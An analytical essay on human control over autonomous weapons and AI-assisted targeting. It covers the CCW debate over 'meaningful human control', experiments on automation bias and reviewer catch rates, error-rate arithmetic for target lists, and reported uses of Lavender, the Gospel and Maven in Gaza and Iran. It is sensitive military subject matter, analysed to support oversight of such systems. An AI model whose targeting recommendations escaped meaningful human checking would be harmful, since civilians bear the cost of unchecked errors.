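The United States has long preferred the term "judgement" to "control". Pentagon policy calls for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) explains that American officials consider "control" misleading because it may suggest that a weapon needs constant human input. They also argue that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon but exercise little judgement, reflexively approving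 the strikes it recommends.

This dispute is partly about what "control" means. The American argument uses the word for authority and technical means, whereas Article 36 also includes knowledge and judgement. On either view, something important is missing when an officer signs files unread. The American phrase works at least as well in this case, and arguably describes the fault more directly. It is less useful when a well-informed commander cannot reach a weapon that is about to hit the wrong vehicle, because the commander's good judgement then has no effect.

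Article 36 prefers "meaningful" because it is general and implies human meaning rather than administrative procedure. The group concedes that the word is vague but notes that "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" would be equally vague until states defined them. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) see a diplomatic advantage in the word's "constructive ambiguity", which lets states discuss control without first agreeing on what autonomy is. It also lets them endorse "meaningful human control" while expecting different things of their armed forces.

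The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was a compromise. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), drafted by the expert group at the Geneva talks (the GGE on LAWS), says such judgement and control is "needed to ensure" that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. Supporters of the phrase in May 2025 included Australia, Brazil, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the ICRC, according to Varella's *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (2025). Brazil called it an elegant way to reflect that the control required depends on the weapon, the environment and the mission. Austria and Belgium also supported it, but would have preferred to include "meaningful".

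Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the phrase. Russia considered it subjective and unrelated to international law. The United States objected that states interpret such terms differently, and that combining judgement and control in one standard would leave even more room for disagreement. South Korea shared the concern about differing interpretations and suggested explaining the phrase in a footnote or a one-page note.

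The delegations' definitions at that meeting partly support the American complaint. South Africa treated control as direct operation of the weapon and judgement as the higher-level decision to authorise its use. The United Kingdom described judgement as the ability to decide and control as the means of ensuring human intervention and limiting the weapon's effects. Germany said control includes an element of judgement.

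Human Rights Watch objected to "context-appropriate" for a different reason. It argued that the amount of control available should determine whether a context is suitable for a weapon, rather than the context determining how much control is required. For example, an army might want to use an autonomous weapon in a crowded city where the enemy jams radio links, and argue that little supervision is appropriate there because little is possible. On Human Rights Watch's view, the army should not use the weapon there. This reading is safer for civilians and fits the draft better, since the draft tied control to compliance with the law, which applies equally when radio links are jammed.

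By January 2026, Human Rights Watch was telling delegations that the substance of the standard mattered more than the term used for it. The elements that states agreed in September 2026 use "control" and "human judgement" without "meaningful".

### Does the law already require control?

No rule of IHL says in so many words that a human must control every weapon. Advocates of control derive the requirement from the existing rules on attack:

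1. IHL requires evaluative judgements, such as whether the expected civilian harm is excessive.
2. People must make these judgements.
3. They can do so only if they know enough about the particular attack.
4. Therefore, people must have control over each attack.

The conclusion also relies on the duty to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Someone who knows that an attack has become unlawful but cannot stop it cannot fulfil that duty.

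**Evaluative judgements.** SIPRI and the ICRC report that some experts believe technology could one day overcome the difficulties autonomous weapons have in applying IHL. Programmers might, for instance, instruct a weapon not to fire at a tank if it detects more than two civilians within the blast radius. But choosing that limit is itself a value judgement, made before anyone knows what the tank will be doing. The limit may be too lax for a tank parked in a repair yard and too strict for one shelling a crowded hospital.

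A better objection is that some attacks require hardly any evaluation. An incoming missile over an empty sea is plainly a military target, and shooting it down endangers no civilians. Advocates can reply that the captain made the necessary judgement when switching the gun on, and that nothing has happened since to invalidate it. That is true, but it also shows that, by their argument, very little control is needed in such cases.

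Even states sceptical of a control requirement largely accept that people must make the legal judgements about using a weapon. At the May 2025 meeting, the United States objected to a background paper that described weapons as applying proportionality, because that duty falls on the person using the weapon.

The dispute is over when people must make these judgements. A commander could make all the necessary ones before launch, by choosing the weapon, its targets and its area of operation. For actions too fast for human intervention, *Meaningful Human Command* similarly proposes that people draw up "advance control directives" before deployment. Article 36, however, argues that the law requires people to judge each attack on a specific objective in the circumstances at the time, and that programming this judgement into a machine is an abdication of human legal agency.

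Article 36's reply is too broad if it rules out every judgement made in advance, because artillery crews also decide before their shells land. A better test, from SIPRI and the ICRC, is whether the assumptions behind the attack will remain valid until the weapon strikes. A commander can reasonably assume that a warship will still be a warship in an hour. But enemy soldiers may leave a house within ten minutes, so someone must keep checking that they are still there.

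**Knowledge of the particular attack.** Soldiers have always attacked with incomplete information, and IHL requires them only to do what is feasible. But a commander who chooses a weapon that rules out a final check, when one that allows it is available, is partly to blame for the missing information, as is a force that cuts short its own checks.

It is also unclear what counts as one attack. SIPRI and the ICRC say that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, because anything in the area that matches its target profile is then in danger. On another interpretation, an attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target. If the attack begins at activation, one human judgement may have to cover everything the weapon does until it stops.

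Article 36 worries that armed forces will interpret "attack" even more broadly. A commander might treat a month of autonomous strikes across a province as one attack, and judge only whether the operation as a whole is justified. The group argues that this would defeat the purpose of the rules, but concedes that existing law does not specify exactly where an attack must end. The lack of a clear limit weakens the claim that existing law contains a precise requirement of control, and strengthens the case for a new rule.

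The United States and Australia told the May 2025 meeting that human control is a means of complying with IHL, not a separate legal requirement. The United States added that control is only one such means. The United Kingdom agreed that IHL does not expressly require human control, but called it essential for compliance.

The British position seems right. If an army cannot predict or limit a weapon's effects without control, obeying the law requires control, whether or not a treaty uses the word. The United States has since moved closer to this view. In September 2026 its delegation praised the expert group for explaining "the necessity for control and human judgment" in complying with IHL, according to an automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

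Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. It described human control as an important element in ensuring compliance, but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods. Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. The disagreement is therefore mainly about who decides how much control is enough.

According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said at the end of the September talks that the agreed references to control and judgement created no legal standards beyond existing IHL and did not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Few participants had demanded constant direct control. The ICRC had told the May 2025 meeting that control need not mean direct physical control at all times, and Germany expected people to exercise most control before the weapon selects a target.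 Human Rights Watch came closer to the view Türkiye rejected, arguing that people should exercise control at the time of the attack and not long before, though this need not mean constant control.

Whether rules on control would add anything to existing law depends on which rules states adopt. A general duty to keep enough control to comply with IHL would mostly spell out what IHL already implies. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also proposes a rule that would go further, restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. These are military objectives however they are used. A bus, by contrast, becomes one when an army uses it to carry troops, but may be civilian again by the time the weapon strikes.

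Existing IHL permits an attack on the bus while it is a military objective, if the attacker also follows the rules on proportionality and precautions. The ICRC's proposal would forbid using an autonomous weapon for that attack, however careful the commander is. This proposal and the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would both change the law, so opponents can argue that they are unwise but not that they are redundant. Austria noted in 2025 that states have added to IHL before to address humanitarian concerns, including with the treaty on cluster munitions.

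### What if the machine is more accurate?

Suppose a machine wrongly attacks civilians in 1% of engagements and human crews do so in 3%. Over 1,000 engagements, crews would make 20 more wrongful attacks than the machine. If the law is meant to protect civilians, it seems perverse to require a form of control that leads to more civilian deaths. Russia made a version of this argument in September 2026, when it said that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm of using force.

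The objection has some historical support. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. SIPRI and the ICRC list the case as an example of operators trusting an automated system too little.

People can keep control of a machine without doing its job by hand, which the objection usually overlooks. A commander could use the machine with the 1% error rate, but only in a closed area, for one hour and with a working off switch. If those limits prevented half of its errors, there would be five wrongful attacks, compared with ten without the limits and 30 by human crews. The conflict is between accuracy and a rule that someone must approve every shot. Such a rule could cause deaths where people are slower or less accurate than the machine, as they are likely to be against incoming missiles.

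The 1% figure also has to hold where the army uses the weapon. The wolf classifier looked excellent until someone asked how it would classify a husky in the snow. A targeting model tested on desert roads may do much worse in a town where farmers drive old army trucks. Someone has to know when the test results no longer apply and be able to withdraw the weapon, which is a form of control. Accuracy in recognising a tank also does not show whether destroying it would justify killing the people in the bus beside it.

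Another reply would apply even to a perfectly accurate weapon. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), argues that human control protects the dignity of human life. SIPRI and the ICRC add that a soldier can show mercy to an enemy they may lawfully kill, but a weapon that fires whenever its sensors find a match removes that possibility unless a supervisor can intervene in time.

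Supporters of this reply should acknowledge that if the machine really were more accurate, forbidding it would mean that more civilians die, and their families might reasonably ask how the rule had respected their dignity. The argument from dignity is most persuasive for weapons that select people as targets. It has almost no force for a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, because the lives that depend on the decision are mostly those of the people aboard.

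## How well people check machine recommendations

Most proposals for human control assume that a person who reviews a machine's recommendation will catch at least some of its mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to check too little, can let mistakes through. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable, which can lead people to discard correct advice.

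### What a reviewer adds

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets, and 100 of them are civilians or buildings with no military use. If the force attacked every target, 10% of its attacks would hit people or buildings it should have spared.

Suppose reviewers reject 5% of the 900 correct proposals, leaving 855. If they catch 30% of the 100 wrong ones, 70 of the 925 approved targets are wrong, or about 7.6%. If they catch 80%, 20 of the 875 approved targets are wrong, or about 2.3%.

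| Reviewers' behaviour | Correct targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Reject 5% of correct and 30% of wrong targets | 855 | 70 | 7.6% |
| Reject 5% of correct and 80% of wrong targets | 855 | 20 | 2.3% |
| Reject 45% of correct and 45% of wrong targets | 495 | 55 | 10% |

The reviewers in the last row are very strict but cannot tell correct targets from wrong ones. They reduce wrongful attacks only by reducing the total number of attacks, which the army could also have done by rejecting proposals at random. The number of proposals reviewers reject is therefore weak evidence of whether they can recognise a mistake. To judge that, the army would need to know how often they reject wrong targets and how often they reject correct ones.

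The catch rates of 30% and 80% are assumptions. Armed forces do not seem to publish measured rates, so the best evidence comes from experiments.

### Experiments on military tasks

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a simple military task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, judging by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers told participants that the recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser was either extensively tested or still in testing. The recommendations were correct or incorrect at random.

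Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that they come to understand its limits as they learn more.

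This curve shows who is easily influenced but not who catches errors, because changing an answer was sometimes right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to want advice.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point, as reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They analysed rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer and the picture showed enough to settle who was right. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. They rejected correct advice about as often as the comparison group did (44.4% and 45.1%).

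These percentages understate how often people made each error, because they are shares of all disagreements, whether the AI was right or wrong. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. For the same reason, both groups must have rejected more than 45% of the correct advice that contradicted them.

The cadets resisted bad advice better, but partly because they were less willing to change their minds about anything. They were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice compared with 52%, although the model adjusts for this. The experiment could not detect errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine raised no alert.

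*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, comes closer to real targeting. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they built a replica of a military targeting tool and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy civilian harm. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but urges caution because this is a single study with clear limitations.

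This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically trust a machine more than a colleague, but weaker evidence that they would catch the machine's mistakes. Like the strict reviewers in the table, someone can approve fewer of the software's proposals and still be unable to tell which ones are wrong.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an Australian experiment in which AI had hardly any effect in either direction. The participants, 81 trainee officers, acted as gunners protecting a patrol. They each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided in each one whether to shoot a person who approached. Some clips carried labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference.

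The researchers had warned participants that labels could be wrong. The study had only 81 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The full report, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), limits the finding to fairly simple situations where people feel confident in what they see for themselves.

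### When the advice is hard to check

Experiments in medicine are less reassuring. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists did best, but their share of correct ratings still fell from 82% when the suggestion was right to 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' share fell from 80% to 20%.

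Language models can be persuasive even after repeated failures. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a consistently unhelpful model still persuaded participants 61% of the time when they were unsure of their first answer. The rate fell to 21%, not significantly above chance, only when participants were very confident and received feedback showing that the model was unhelpful.

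AI advice can also discourage people from admitting ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when participants earned money for accuracy. The study used questions designed so that the AI was almost always wrong, so the size of the effect with a generally reliable system is unknown. When a target file contains little evidence, "I don't know" is often the right answer for the reviewer to give, and it should stop the attack.

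The military and medical results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differed in how easily people could check the machine. The cadets could compare an aircraft's wings with a guide, and the Australian trainees could see whether a man was holding a rifle. A radiologist looking at an ambiguous shadow on a mammogram has no such easy check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. A target file built from phone records, intercepted calls and a machine's score is also hard to verify, so the medical results are probably the better guide to how well people will check it.

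### The Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. On 2 April another killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They add that established practice favoured the automated settings. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, automation and the speed of automated action were probably enough to cause the loss of the Tornado. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist with long experience of the system, blames "a complex mix of human and machine failures".

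The F/A-18 case shows that several human checks may add little. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that a military investigation found that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. One would expect them to make the same mistake if they all relied on much the same data.

Neither accident proves automation bias, though. An operator may believe the display because they have only seconds to decide and no other source of information. The two accidents also don't show how often crews correctly overruled the machine.

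The task was also unusually hard because missile attacks were so rare compared with aircraft flights. A Pentagon advisory panel cited by Brookings counted nine missile attacks that Patriots might have been expected to counter in the first 30 days, compared with 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, crews would have seen 41 false alarms and nine real attacks.

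After the shootdowns, commanders barred crews from using the fully automatic mode, according to The National Interest's *Fact*. The ban would not have saved the F/A-18 if the operators themselves believed the jet was a missile. A similar mistake happened in December 2024, when the crew of a US Navy ship mistook an American Super Hornet for a Houthi missile and shot it down over the Red Sea, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both aviators ejected safely.

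The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own wrong judgement.

The case shows that human review can introduce a fatal error. But one correct identification cannot establish how often Aegis was wrong, so the case does not show that the system should have decided alone. It is also a poor example of general distrust of machines, since people under stress can misread or ignore correct information from any source.

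### Workload

A reviewer also needs time. Some reports put the review time in Gaza at 20 seconds per proposal. At that rate, one person can review 200 proposals in just over an hour. At 30 minutes each, the same number would take 100 hours, or five hours for each member of a 20-person team.

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a US Army corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. If a force moves the other 1,980 people elsewhere, it loses most of the people who could have checked the results.

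Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that identifies 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. If each target took half an hour to review, the human process would require 50 hours of review a year and the AI system 25 hours a day.

Software can generate plans even faster than targets. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes an American test in which two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Reading one program's output at 20 seconds per solution would take more than 33 hours. Nobody would read it all, so the software that selected the few solutions people saw would determine much of the decision.

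People check less when they are overloaded. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites earlier research in which people were especially likely to skip independent checks under mental strain. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants changed their answers three to four percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Neither result shows how many more errors a reviewer catches with each extra minute, so they can't be used to set a minimum review time. Extra time also doesn't help unless reviewers have something to check the recommendation against. A reviewer who spends half an hour rereading the software's summary will not find an error in the underlying data, but might find it in five minutes with a new satellite image.

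### Which remedies work?

*Training* helps, but how much is uncertain. The cadets' results are encouraging, but cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point and differ from other young people in many ways besides their training. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short introduction to AI could make people more trusting of it than no introduction would.

Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. A randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, compared physicians who received some wrong advice with those who received only error-free advice. The medical newsletter AI-Rx reports that the error-free group scored 84.9% and the other group scored 14 percentage points lower, even though the physicians were free to ignore the advice. Training should therefore include practice at catching errors in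 the kind of file reviewers will see, and a force should not treat a certificate as proof that reviewers can catch them.

*Showing uncertainty* works only if people use the information. Cadets used it, changing their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. Comparable members of the public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. None of the military experiments tested a more useful display, which would mark which parts of a target file are doubtful. A reviewer can investigate a warning that "the building's use was last confirmed in 2019", but is mostly encouraged to agree by a label such as "confidence: 87%".

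Explanations can lead people to trust a machine's recommendation too much. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information removed the gap between trust in the software and trust in human analysts. This helps if the software deserved more trust, but it could equally make a wrong recommendation more convincing. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. An explanation that links to the original photograph is therefore better than a fluent description of it, because people can check the recommendation against the photograph.

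Having people record their own judgement before they see the machine's has better support. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance. Horowitz and Kahn's experiment and the West Point experiment both used this order, which may partly explain why few participants followed bad advice, though neither included a group that saw the advice first. The method is weaker when people are unsure, as the 61% persuaded by the unhelpful language model had also given an answer beforehand.

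Having reviewers judge the evidence before they see the machine's recommendation is also harder in target generation, since they are looking at the building only because the software proposed it. A force could still show a reviewer the images and intercepts without the score or label and ask what the evidence shows. This takes longer, but it produces an independent opinion, whereas a reviewer who first sees "probable weapons store" has to argue against that label to reach a different conclusion.

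*Seeded errors* are wrong proposals that supervisors mix into the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. The evidence that they keep people alert is indirect. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Occasional errors might keep reviewers checking. Feedback may also help, since language models changed even confident participants' answers 44% of the time when there was no feedback.

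The stronger argument for seeding is that it measures the catch rate. If supervisors plant 50 wrong targets and reviewers catch 15, the estimated rate is 30%, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%. The planted errors must resemble real ones, such as an outdated entry for a school, because catching an obvious error, such as a tank in the middle of a lake, shows little about whether reviewers would catch realistic ones. Supervisors also need a reliable way to remove the planted targets before anyone can attack them, so exercises are the safest place to start. Trials of the whole human-machine team before fielding can use the same method.

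*Workload limits* have little direct experimental support, but there is a strong arithmetical case for them. If ten reviewers can each work carefully for six hours a day, they can check 120 proposals a day at half an hour each. If the force's software produces 200, the force should hold back 80 or find more reviewers rather than cut each review to 18 minutes. Some valid targets will escape, and commanders may object to that, but the alternative is to attack targets that nobody has properly checked. A minimum review time is not enough on its own, because a bored reviewer can leave a file open for half an hour without reading it.

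These remedies work best together. With enough time, reviewers can look at the original evidence, and recording their own view first gives them a reason to do so. Seeding errors then tests whether these measures are working. If a force could adopt only one remedy, a workload limit would be the best choice, since the others achieve little when reviewers have only 20 seconds.

### Unaided people also err

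Defenders of military AI can reply that all this compares machines and their reviewers with an ideal human who does not exist. In one set of clips in the Australian experiment, for instance, trainees made the wrong decision far more often when the approaching person held a camera instead of a rifle. The AI labels did not cause these errors, in which trainees shot someone who posed no threat.

*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that human staff in the US Air Force's DASH 3 experiment took about 19 minutes to produce plans for a simulated battle, and that only 48% of the plans were viable. The best AI tool reached 97%, and AI systems could produce plans in under a minute. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) notes that Air Force training does not typically cover such a scenario, and that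 the 97% figure is for the best of several tools. The gap of 49 percentage points is still hard to dismiss, even though planning a route for a bomber is a different skill from recognising a school.

People can also fail to benefit from a machine's good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

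The reply works against anyone who wants to return to unaided human targeting because they assume it is safer. It is a weaker argument for removing the reviewer, because overall accuracy treats rejecting a correct target as equally bad as approving a wrong one. In the example of 1,000 targets, reviewers who catch 30% of the wrong ones remove 30 wrong targets but also reject 45 correct ones. Correct decisions fall from 900 to 885, so by this measure the review makes the system worse.

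Yet the force makes 30 fewer attacks on people or places it should have spared. Killing a family by mistake is irreversible, while analysts can usually propose a wrongly rejected warehouse again the next day with better evidence. But for a ship's crew with a missile 40 seconds away, wrongly rejecting a correct warning may be just as irreversible.

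## Human control over target generation

Human control over target generation has to cover how the software is set up as well as the review of each target file. Before a reviewer opens a file, other people have already decided which data the software searches, what it looks for, and how suspicious a person or building must seem to be added to the target list.

### From raw data to a target file

The software first *joins its data sources*. It might link a phone number, a face on a checkpoint camera and a name in an intercepted call to one person, or match a street address to a set of coordinates. A wrong link can attach one person's history to someone else. Automating this step also accounts for much of the time that software saves. CSIS reports that Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led the Pentagon's Project Maven, recalled that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering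 data and 3% analysing it.

The software then *scores* each candidate by its resemblance to known examples. A building might score highly because trucks arrive at night, and a person because of whom they phone and where they sleep. The scores depend on who chose the examples. If analysts have labelled police officers and clerks as fighters, the software will tend to give other police officers and clerks high scores. A score is also not a probability. The man in the Airwars story scores 7 out of 10, but that means a 70% chance of being a fighter only if checks have shown that about 70% of people with that score are fighters.

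Someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which a candidate goes on the list. The software ranks the candidates above it, and the ranking affects which ones staff examine first, or at all. Finally, the software produces a target file with a location, a summary and some of the evidence. Analysts can question what is in the file, but they may never learn about evidence that the software missed.

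Systems that propose people as targets go through the same steps as systems that propose objects, but their results are harder to check. Analysts can check a supposed weapons store against a new photograph, which might show a playground there, but they have to infer whether someone belongs to an armed group from contacts, movements and conversations. A list of people can also become a list of buildings, because a force may attack people at home, where their families live too.

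### What an error rate is a share of

Suppose a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 20,000 (2%) are fighters. The software correctly flags 90% of the fighters, or 18,000 people, and wrongly flags 1% of the other 980,000 adults, or 9,800 people. About 35% of the 27,800 people on the resulting list are not fighters.

As with false missile alarms, the share is high because real cases are rare, with 49 non-fighters for every fighter. Several different figures could all pass for the system's "error rate":

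| Possible meaning of "error rate" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Non-fighters whom the software flags | 9,800 of 980,000 | 1% |
| Fighters whom it misses | 2,000 of 20,000 | 10% |
| All adults whom it misclassifies | 11,800 of 1,000,000 | About 1.2% |
| Names on the list that are not fighters | 9,800 of 27,800 | About 35% |

An official could truthfully call this software 98.8% accurate, though software that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate. The last figure in the table matters most to a reviewer because it is the chance that the next file describes someone the force must not attack.

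That figure also varies by region. If only 0.5% of adults in another region are fighters, the same software flags 4,500 fighters and 9,950 other people, so 69% of the people on its list are not fighters. A test in the first region would not have revealed this higher error rate.

The threshold matters just as much. Suppose a commander who wants a longer list lowers the threshold, so that the software detects 95% of fighters but flags 3% of everyone else. The list grows by 20,600 names, of whom only 1,000 are fighters, and 61% of the whole list is now wrong. A stricter threshold might detect 60% of fighters and flag 0.1% of everyone else. The list would shrink to 12,980 names, about 8% of them wrong, but it would miss 8,000 fighters.

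Published accuracy figures for Maven are hard to interpret because they don't specify the type of error. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The main risk would be failing to find targets if the software missed 40% of the tanks in its test images. But if 40% of the objects it labelled as tanks were something else, a force relying on it could bomb many farm vehicles by mistake. The figures are also old, and Maven has changed since.

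### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's war in Gaza produced the best-known dispute over target generation. *Lavender* (Abraham 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, reported that the army had used an AI system to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. A companion system, Habsora or "the Gospel", proposes buildings and other objects as targets.

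The most serious allegations come from unnamed intelligence officers. They say staff spent only seconds on each name, mostly confirming that the target was a man (Fortune, 2024). Fortune could not verify their accounts. One source describes having permission to kill 15 to 20 civilians in a strike on a low-ranked person (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

GZERO Media gives two reported figures for Lavender, 37,000 potential targets and a 10% error rate. If the 10% is the share of people on the list who were wrongly identified, about 3,700 of them were not fighters. It can hardly be the share of all civilians who were wrongly flagged, because Gaza had roughly a million adults, and close to 100,000 civilians would then have been on a list of 37,000. If it is the share of fighters the system missed, it cannot be used to work out how many civilians were on the list.

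*The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024, updated October 2026) is the Israeli military's own account of Habsora and Lavender. It confirms that both tools exist and that the IDF first used Habsora operationally in 2021. According to the IDF, Habsora combines datasets and suggests objects for an analyst to research, while Lavender is a "general-purpose database" that links records about members of armed groups and is not a list of people whom the army may attack. The IDF says that neither tool may be the sole basis for identifying a target. An analyst must examine each suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

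Some of this disagreement is about the meaning of "target". Suggesting buildings for an analyst to investigate is target generation, but the IDF uses "target" only for what its analysts have approved. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

Much of the IDF's account describes its rules, whereas the officers described what they did. Both could be accurate if staff broke the rules or met them only formally, for example with a ten-second human check. But the accounts conflict on what Lavender does. In a statement preserved in the AI Incident Database, the IDF denies using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", which is what the officers say Lavender does. Settling this would require access to the software and its logs, and no independent inspection of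 either appears to be public.

Later work has added more allegations and legal analysis than technical proof. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak discuss their analysis of Lavender, in which they conclude that the system violates IHL. Their conclusion depends on the accuracy of reporting on how the army used the system. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), Ben Daniel argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions.

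Ben Daniel's article also describes political pressure for more targets. According to the summary in Anadolu Ajansı's *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026), the chief of staff told ministers 48 hours into the war that the army had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. By day 35 the army had announced 15,000 targets, roughly double the total for the 51-day war of 2014.

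These numbers imply that the pace fell from 750 targets a day in the first two days to about 410 a day afterwards. If the numbers are right, the software's main effect may have been to keep the army from running out of targets.

### Iran in 2026

The US was using AI to find targets before the war with Iran. Airwars reports that in 2024 Central Command's chief technology officer said machine learning had helped identify the targets of particular US strikes. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty from those strikes.

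The scale of the strikes in Iran was new. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Al-Monitor (2026) cites an estimate of 300 to 500 a day after the first three weeks.

Claims about Maven's capacity are much higher. Rudaw, citing the Washington Post, reports that adding language models raised capacity to 5,000 targets a day, from fewer than 100 before AI. CSIS reports an official's estimate that image recognition made targeting ten times faster and language models made it another five times faster. Multiplying 100 by ten and then by five also gives 5,000, so the two claims may well have the same origin. Neither measures how many of the proposed targets were correct.

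The software's contribution to each proposal is less clear. According to press reports relayed by The Decoder, Maven suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Maven used Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest.

Accounts differ on AI's role in the strike on the school in Minab, the most important test of these tools. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign, who say that the site was probably on a list people had compiled over decades and that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. But Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes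 Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). 凤凰网 summarises American reporting that lists over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and old images among the causes.

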